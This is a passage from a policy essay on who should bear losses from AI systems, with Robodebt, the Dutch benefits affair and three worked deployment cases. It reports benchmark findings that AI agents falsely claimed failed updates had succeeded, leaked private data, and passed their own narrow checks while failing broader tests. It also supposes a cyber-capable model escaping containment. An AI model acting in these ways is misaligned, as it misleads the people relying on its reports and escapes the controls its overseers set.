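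The UK founded the first such body in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It tests models with developers' agreement and cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five leading American developers had agreed to give CAISI access before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got around its refusals.

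CAISI lacks some of the protections that Williamson thought necessary. It has no permanent basis in law. Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally answering to a White House office. This arrangement could make the test results less credible if the president's staff favour one developer or dislike another.

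CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and its work includes following international competition in AI. A body that helps companies compete may be reluctant to publish results that hurt them.

Secrecy makes bias harder to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people need verifiable evidence about AI rather than "institutional faith". A government has good reason to hide the details of a test involving biological weapons, but much less reason to hide who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails.

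Public testing provides information and perhaps some precaution, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm. If a tester misses a danger, the developer and the victims still bear the loss.

### Operating systems in policing, defence and welfare

Most governments buy AI systems and operate them with their own staff. This splits control between the supplier, which knows how the system works, and the agency, which decides where to use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret on commercial grounds. A public operator needs the right to inspect the systems it buys so that it can assess the risks it is taking responsibility for.

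Hart and colleagues explain that nobody wants to privatise an army, because its owners could withhold their weapons in an emergency until the government paid them more. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of disloyalty, but it might have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting against it, and by then it could be too late.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly fits this pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to relax its model's guardrails on autonomous weapons. The government saw a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. But the refusal also restrained a dangerous use of AI, and a federal judge later called the Pentagon's response "Orwellian". If the Pentagon had built the model itself, no outside company could have refused. Public ownership protects the state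 from its suppliers, but it can also remove a check on the state that protects the public.

The argument for having the state run welfare systems itself is that hidden cuts fall on claimants who can't go elsewhere. This assumes that the government cares more about those claimants than a contractor would. Events in Australia and the Netherlands tested that assumption.

### Developing the most capable models

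In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work). It proposed long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI companies. The public would fund such a programme, but the companies could keep much of the control unless the contracts gave it to the government.

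Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested in 2023 that a group of countries create a single secure facility with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and ban such work elsewhere. Several milder European proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would pool researchers and computing power without necessarily closing private laboratories.

The safety argument for a public project is that the state would have less incentive to skip precautions. A private developer keeps the money and time it saves by skipping one, while most of the resulting danger falls on other people. A state project could delay a model without losing customers, wouldn't be racing against domestic rivals, and could guard the model like a military secret.

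A state-run project might still race against other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to stop the United States from building a decisive advantage, possibly by sabotaging the project. Such a race could push officials to cut testing, just as competition for customers pushes companies to. An international project would reduce this danger only if the main rivals joined.

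A single project also concentrates power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson saw this as a major reason for caution about merging Western efforts. Several developers can expose each other's mistakes and offer customers an alternative. The leaders of a single project could use its models against their political opponents, and staff who objected would have no other project to join.

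Private laboratories have produced most of the recent advances in AI, so a state takeover might slow progress, including progress on safety. That is a serious drawback if the aim is better medicines, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count some delay as a benefit.

The case for a public monopoly seems much weaker than the case for public testing. If a public tester performs badly, other protections remain. But a state that owned the only advanced AI project would have to regulate itself, pay for its own accidents and decide whether the public could learn about them.

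### When the state does not pay

A rich state can pay for larger losses than any company, but it can also make itself hard to sue. A 1946 law allows people to sue the United States federal government for negligence, but not under strict liability or over decisions that involve policy judgement.

Nuclear weapons tests in Nevada show how much this exception can matter. People who lived downwind sued over cancers they blamed on fallout, and in 1984 a judge found the government liable in several cases because it had failed to warn them properly. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987, ruling that decisions about how to run the tests were matters of policy. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly three decades after the last atmospheric tests in Nevada. It originally offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in the affected areas. A court could see a decision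 about how much testing a government AI model needs as very similar to the decisions about how to run the nuclear tests.

International bodies can be even harder to sue. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN has legal immunity. An international AI project would need a treaty that gave victims a court where they could bring claims.

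When the state pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers and usually not from the officials who made the decision. The payment often comes years later, under a different government. An agency that overspends because of compensation claims may get a larger budget, whereas a company in the same position could go bankrupt. Officials can still lose their jobs or reputations, but only if someone establishes what they did.

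### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been paid too much welfare. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reports were correct or face a debt.

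But eligibility depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The averaging method would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If that income would have reduced her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the system would produce a false debt of A$5,200 (13 × A$400).

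The recipients bore the loss first. They repaid money they didn't owe, or spent weeks looking for old payslips. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, for more than A$14,000. SBS reports that some people went hungry and others died by suicide.

Individual lawsuits didn't stop the scheme quickly. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. The government finally conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. The class action began the same month.

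The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement, which the court approved in June 2021. The government agreed to pay interest and not to collect invalid debts. Like many settlements, it rested on what the claimants could prove at the time. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported that lawyers had told the government in 2014 it would need to change the law to use the averaging method. The Conversation reports that the claimants appealed against the settlement in September 2024 and added new claims based on the commission's findings.

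The government settled again in September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the amounts.

| Payment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | A$751 million | Money that people should never have paid |
| First settlement | A$112 million | Interest, including legal costs |
| Second settlement | A$475 million | Compensation for harm |
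| Costs of the second settlement | A$13.5 million, plus up to A$60 million | Lawyers and administration |

These payments come to about A$1.4 billion, more than half of which returned people's own money. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) gives a total of more than A$2 billion, which appears to include debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, so the average payment will be A$3,800. The court appointed the law firm Gordon Legal to administer the settlement. According to Services Australia, the firm expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start the individually assessed ones in mid-2028, nine years after Robodebt ended.

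Hart and colleagues' basic model rules out this outcome because it assumes that the government weighs any loss of quality before it approves a saving. In Robodebt, the government itself wanted the savings and had counted them in its budget. The people harmed had little money or political influence. A contractor might have behaved just as badly, but the government would then have had less reason to defend the method.

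Taxpayers eventually bore the loss. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland announced the A$475 million in compensation and blamed the previous government. In 2024 the head of Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. None had to contribute to the compensation, and the code provided no penalty for those who had already left.

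### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. For years it demanded that parents repay an entire year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it chose which claims to check using a self-learning system whose risk scores depended partly on whether a parent had Dutch nationality.

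The courts offered little protection until October 2019, when the highest administrative court stopped upholding the demands for full repayment. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised victims at least €30,000 each. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government.

The data protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. These fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, whereas a fine on a company takes money from its owners. Their main effect was therefore to publicise the findings.

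### Conditions for public operation

People harmed by a public AI system need a right to compensation that doesn't depend on a later government's goodwill. The law that authorises the system should waive the state's immunity and cover financial loss and distress as well as physical injury. Under such a law, victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme might have received compensation for distress before a royal commission examined officials' conduct.

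Compensation should also affect the agency's budget, but not so suddenly that it has to cut services. England's public hospitals pay into a shared fund for negligence claims, and each hospital's contribution depends partly on its claims record. Hospitals that meet maternity safety standards get some of the money back. An agency that uses AI could pay a similar premium, which would give its managers a reason to care about errors before anyone sues.

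An auditor outside the agency should check the system's results and publish the findings. This can be cheap. If half of all Robodebt cases were wrong, a random sample of 400 would probably have shown the error rate to within 5 percentage points. At A$500 a case, that audit would have cost A$200,000. The auditor also needs direct access to records, because officials may not be truthful. The royal commission found that officials had tried to mislead Australia's ombudsman when he examined Robodebt in 2017.

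Finally, someone outside the agency must have the power to stop the system. If a court can only cancel one person's debt, the agency can keep sending debt letters to other people. An order to stop the system should halt the harmful action but keep essential services running, for example by suspending debt collection while benefits continue.

These conditions are hardest to meet in a secret project to build advanced AI. Since 1988, an independent safety board with access to classified information has overseen the US government's nuclear weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations to the Energy Department. The board of a public AI project would need authority to halt a training run. If a government won't accept these limits, a private operator may be the better choice, since victims can sue it and officials can regulate it without admitting their own mistakes. That advantage disappears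 if the government shares its immunity with the contractor, as American courts have sometimes allowed for military equipment built to the government's specifications.

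## Three deployments taken through the tests

The tests give very different results for a shop's refund system, a hospital's diagnostic software and a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Figures without a source are assumptions, which readers can replace if they have better ones.

### A retailer's refund system

A British online retailer uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. The agent handles 100,000 requests a year, averaging £60 each. It wrongly approves 2% of them and wrongly refuses another 2%. The retailer has £30 million in net assets. It pays the vendor £40,000 a year, which is also the most the vendor would owe after a failure.

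The retailer bears the cost of the wrong approvals, about £120,000 a year. The wrong refusals cost customers the same amount, but they can claim it back. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a British business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts. It had to pay C$650.88 plus interest and fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*.

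The retailer already bears the loss from wrong approvals, and it also controls the risk, because it decides how much the AI agent can refund and when a person must approve. If a check on large refunds costs £40,000 a year and cuts wrong approvals from 2% to 0.5%, it saves the retailer £90,000, so the retailer will buy it.

The retailer can check the AI agent's work against payment and delivery records, and shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models access to a simulated company's systems and set them 41 tasks, each with a trap. In one, a customer had written on a support ticket that the company had approved a 20% credit, although staff had refused it. In another, the system rejected an update to a patient's ticket, and the agent had to report this instead of claiming the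 update had gone through. The models committed a violation, such as a false claim or a leak of private data, in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. Even the best four did so in 22–24%. Ordinary refund requests rarely contain traps, so the error rate in a real shop should be lower.

Wrong refusals are harder to correct because the retailer gains from them. If only one customer in five complains, the retailer keeps £96,000 a year that it owes. A better contract with the vendor won't help, since neither firm loses by leaving the error alone. Consumer law gives the retailer a reason to fix it, because the retailer risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Competition and Markets Authority also advises businesses to have an experienced person review refund decisions regularly. Reviewing a random sample of 500 refusals a year at £5 each would cost £2,500.

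The worst plausible loss would come from a trick for obtaining refunds that spreads online over a long weekend. If 20,000 people each use it to get £100, the retailer loses £2 million, or about 7% of its assets. A refund limit of £30,000 a day, almost twice the normal amount, would reduce the loss to £90,000 over three days.

This retailer could buy insurance but hardly needs it. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support, has announced a policy that covers the agents' actions. Newsmax reports that the broker Founder Shield includes AI malfunctions and hallucinations in policies for professional services. Such a policy makes more sense for a small shop that could not survive losing £2 million in a weekend. The losses in this case are too small and too easy to trace to justify a new safety rule, a public backstop or public operation.

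The retailer should therefore bear the loss, limit what the AI agent can refund, and check a sample of refusals under existing consumer law.

The error rate is the most uncertain number. At 24%, wrong approvals would cost £1.44 million a year, which the retailer could still pay. But if the AI agent saves £500,000 a year in staff costs, the retailer loses money once the rate exceeds about 8%. It should respond to a high error rate by stopping use of the system rather than making somebody else pay. The arrangement would have to change if the retailer discovered that the AI agent could also read every customer's stored payment details, because a leak could harm far more people than a wrong refund.

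### Diagnostic software in a hospital

A vendor sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans to 300 American hospitals. Each hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 have a bleed. An update makes the software miss an extra 2% of these bleeds, or ten a year at each hospital. Doctors catch eight of the ten, and the other two patients suffer harm worth $1 million each.

The vendor finds the fault after six months. By then each hospital has one injured patient, and the total loss is $300 million. The vendor has $40 million in assets and $25 million of insurance. Each hospital has $10 million of malpractice cover.

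The patients bear the loss until they win a claim. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) says that American malpractice law generally makes doctors answer for negligence even when AI played a part, and that vendors' exposure is limited. But a doctor who reasonably relied on the software may not have been negligent, and the patient would then have to prove a case against the vendor. An executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual told Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* that there were no good answers yet on whether the doctor, hospital or vendor should pay. The same article cites internal insurer data showing that claims involving AI tools rose 14% between 2022 and 2024.

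The vendor and the hospitals could agree on who pays, but patients have no say in the contract. The vendor and the hospitals also each control part of the risk, because the vendor tests the update and the hospital decides how much its doctors rely on it. Liability can encourage doctors to rely on it too much. According to AJMC, a radiologist who disagrees with AI that turns out to be right may look more at fault, so a doctor with doubts has a reason to defer to the software.

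A single hospital would struggle to notice the fault, because it has less than one extra miss a month. All 300 hospitals together have 250 a month, and doctors catch about 200 of them. If hospitals reported each correction to a shared database, the vendor might find the fault in one month instead of six, which would cut the loss from $300 million to $50 million.

The vendor and its insurer could pay only $65 million of the $300 million, or 22%. The hospitals are much better placed because each needs to cover only $1 million. But one malpractice insurer might cover 100 of them and face $100 million of claims from a single update. Insurance Business' *AI creates new insurance risks for digital health firms* adds that one injury can lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once, which gives insurers grounds to dispute who should pay. Specialist AI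 insurance may not cover the shortfall, since Armilla, one of the main specialists, avoids medical diagnostics.

The next test is whether rules must apply before deployment, and here they already do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including most software that diagnoses disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices. The FDA has treated most of them as moderate-risk and cleared them through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The procedure doesn't require a forward-looking trial on patients.

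The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, provided they can independently check the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on which of these tools it would not regulate, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes this as a relaxation of oversight. The exclusion makes sense if doctors do check, but a busy doctor may not.

Changes to a device normally need a new submission. Since 2022, however, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require one. An accepted plan might have covered the faulty update in this example.

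Recalls roughly indicate how often these devices go wrong, although a recall does not mean that a patient was harmed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also be more willing to recall a product, but the figures do not support the idea that manufacturers with more assets make safer devices.

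Testing on patients seems to reduce recalls, though it is hard to say by how much. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After allowing for other differences, they estimated a typical device's first-year risk of recall at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. The most common problem among recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, which supports giving hospitals part of the responsibility.

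The rules for generative AI are still unsettled. The FDA had apparently authorised no generative device by June 2026. In August it published a discussion paper that considers testing such devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, which strengthens the case for guaranteed compensation. Monitoring takes staff, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that an FDA unit with about 40 AI scientists had lost about 15 of them.

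Liability alone would not persuade the vendor to run the shared database. Suppose a faulty update like this one has a 5% chance of happening each year. The database would prevent $12.5 million of expected harm a year. But even if the vendor were liable for everything, it and its insurer would save only an expected $750,000 a year, because with the database they would pay $50 million after an accident instead of $65 million. If the database costs $3 million a year, the FDA should make it a condition of clearance.

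The best arrangement combines device approval and compulsory reporting with a duty on hospitals to compensate patients for software errors, whether or not a doctor was careless. Malpractice policies would have to cover that duty, and hospitals could then recover what they can from the vendor. No public backstop is necessary while hospitals can cover the loss, and a state-run vendor could release a faulty update too.

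The losses depend heavily on how many errors doctors catch. If they caught none, each hospital would have five injured patients after six months and owe $5 million, still within its $10 million of cover. The total across hospitals would be $1.5 billion, so the vendor could pay an even smaller share, but patients would still receive compensation. The arrangement would fail if malpractice insurers began to exclude AI errors. Lawmakers would then need to require the cover or create a fund for injured patients.

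### A model that can carry out cyberattacks

A frontier developer is testing a model that can break into other organisations' computers without human help. The developer could pay $20 billion after an accident and has $300 million of insurance. This example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model causes a cyber catastrophe, either because it escapes a test or because someone misuses it.

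Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, has published an estimate of the size of the catastrophe. It modelled an attack on a major financial payments system and put the possible loss at $3.5 trillion worldwide, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* explains that this is the loss over five years, averaged across three levels of severity. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*.

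The estimate measures lost economic output, and courts would probably award much less in damages. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's also acknowledged such attacks "have never been seen". The figure is useful for judging scale, but not for judging how likely an AI system is to cause the attack.

Most of the people who would bear this loss have no contract with the developer, so they can't bargain for better precautions. They include shop owners who can't take payments and the workers they lay off, and negligence law may give them nothing for purely financial losses. An inspector could check whether a test computer can reach the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have trained the model differently. Tracing an attack is possible if the developer keeps complete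 logs, but may be impossible if a thief runs a stolen copy.

The developer's $20 billion is about 0.6% of the $3.5 trillion, or 0.9% of the loss in the mildest scenario. Insurers can't make up the difference. Global cyber insurance premiums were about $9.2 billion in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023). At that rate, the $3.5 trillion loss equals about 380 years of premiums.

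Suppose better containment costs $50 million a year, including enforcement, and halves the risk. It would prevent $175 million of expected losses a year but save the developer only $1 million in damages, so a rule has to require it. The choice is less obvious if the US government counts only its own citizens' losses, because the benefit is then $55 million, barely more than the cost. Other countries would receive more than two-thirds of the benefit, which is a reason for them to share the cost or agree on common rules.

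A public backstop could pay some victims but would not replace the containment rule. Suppose the government promised to cover losses between $20 billion and $200 billion, at an expected cost of $18 million a year. If it charged the developer an annual fee of that amount and halved the fee for better containment, the developer would save $10 million by improving containment: $9 million on the fee and $1 million in damages. The developer would still refuse to spend $50 million to do so. Most of the $3.5 trillion would also remain with the public.

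Public operation would not solve this problem either, since a state laboratory could cause the same disaster. Having public testers check a private developer's containment would be more useful.

The recommended arrangement starts with containment and record-keeping rules that apply from the first internal test, with public testers to check compliance. The developer should be strictly liable up to the limit of its assets and carry compulsory insurance focused on catastrophic risks, as Trout proposes. A limited, fee-funded public backstop would cover part of the remaining losses.

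The probability matters more than the exact size of the loss. At 1 in 100,000, containment would prevent only $17.5 million of expected catastrophic losses a year, less than its cost. The break-even point is about 1 in 35,000, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. But containment would also prevent smaller break-ins, such as those in 2026. If that saved $33 million a year, the rule would be worthwhile even at 1 in 100,000.

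A finding that anyone can download an equally capable model would be the most likely to change the recommendation. Containing this developer's model would then prevent much less harm, and the money might do more good protecting payment systems and hospitals.

### The three compared

| Test | Refund system | Diagnostic software | Model that can hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the loss | Retailer and its customers | Patients | Mostly strangers |
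| Can others verify care? | Yes, from payment records and samples | Partly, with data from many hospitals | Containment yes, training much less |
| Worst plausible loss and assets | £2 million; retailer has £30 million | $300 million; vendor has $40 million | $3.5 trillion; developer has $20 billion |
| Available cover | On sale, but hardly necessary | $10 million per hospital; $25 million for the vendor | $300 million |
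| Traceability | Easy | Hard for one patient, easier across hospitals | Depends on logs; poor for a stolen copy |
| Arrangement | Retailer pays; consumer law protects customers | Device approval, shared reporting, and compensation from hospitals | Containment rules, public testing, compulsory insurance and a limited backstop |

### How a decision goes wrong

Comparing a firm's assets with its average loss is a common mistake. The hospital software vendor has $65 million to cover expected losses of $15 million a year. It will have no such loss in most years, but in a bad year it will have one of $300 million, which it can't pay in full.

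Performance scores can hide the same problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because an AI agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate requirement, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a safety failure. A buyer could likewise ask for the worst result in 1,000 trials as well as the average.

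Another mistake is to count a capped indemnity as full cover. The retailer's vendor would pay £40,000, or 2%, of a £2 million weekend loss. Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a similar limit in travel booking, where consumer terms often cap liability at the price of the service. It points out that this is little help to a traveller looking for a room at midnight.

Even a generous cap may not cover a deployer's loss if many customers claim at once. If the diagnostic vendor promised each hospital up to $1 million, that would be enough on paper to cover the whole loss, but when all 300 hospitals claimed at once, the vendor's $65 million would give each of them about $217,000. A deployer therefore needs to know how many other customers hold the same promise.

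A certificate can also create false confidence. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI system built a customer-service agent for a retailer and tested it with ten checks of its own. The agent passed all ten but failed two-fifths of a separate set of tests, because those tests covered parts of the retailer's policy that the ten checks did not.

Who writes the standard also matters. AIUC planned to offer the safety standard, the audit and the insurance for AI agents together (Fortune, 2025). A firm that pays for accidents has more reason to be strict than one that only sells certificates. But it still needs customers, and if the policy had a low limit, the firm would lose little when its audit missed a serious danger.

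FDA clearance also proves less than many patients might assume. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that manufacturers compare each new device with an older one, so weak evidence for the first device can carry over to a series of later ones.

Finally, an arrangement that suits one version of a system may not suit the next. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It added AI in 2021, after selling the device for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

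The reports don't establish that AI caused any injury, and the count isn't adjusted for the number of operations that used the device. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a connection. But a hospital that saw such an increase after an update would have had good reason to check its insurance and its surgeons' training without waiting for proof.

### When to assess a deployment again

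Any of the following events could change the answer to at least one of the tests.

- The developer replaces, retrains or updates the model. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) lists unexpected changes in performance after software updates among insurers' concerns. An FDA-approved change plan saves the manufacturer a new application, but the hospital should still check the results.
- The deployer gives the system new permissions. If the retailer lets its AI agent pay suppliers from an account that holds £5 million, the daily limit on refunds no longer describes the worst loss.
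- The product gets a new use. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature, or even one marketing claim, can change whether the FDA regulates it.
- Many more organisations adopt the same model. If 1,500 hospitals used the diagnostic software instead of 300, the vendor could pay about 4% of the total loss instead of 22%.
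- An insurer adds an exclusion or lowers a limit, usually at renewal.
- The party that is supposed to pay loses money, changes owner or moves the system into a subsidiary with few assets.
- An accident or near miss occurs, including at another organisation that uses the same model.
- The law changes. The FDA plans to give priority to AI guidance in its 2027 financial year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, and the EU's new product liability rules apply from December 2026.

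A deployer may not notice when a developer changes a model, so its contract should require the developer to announce each update in advance. The deployer can also keep a few hundred old cases with known answers and run them through the system every week. If the retailer's AI agent starts approving refunds it used to refuse, the retailer can lower the daily limit that afternoon and investigate the cause later.
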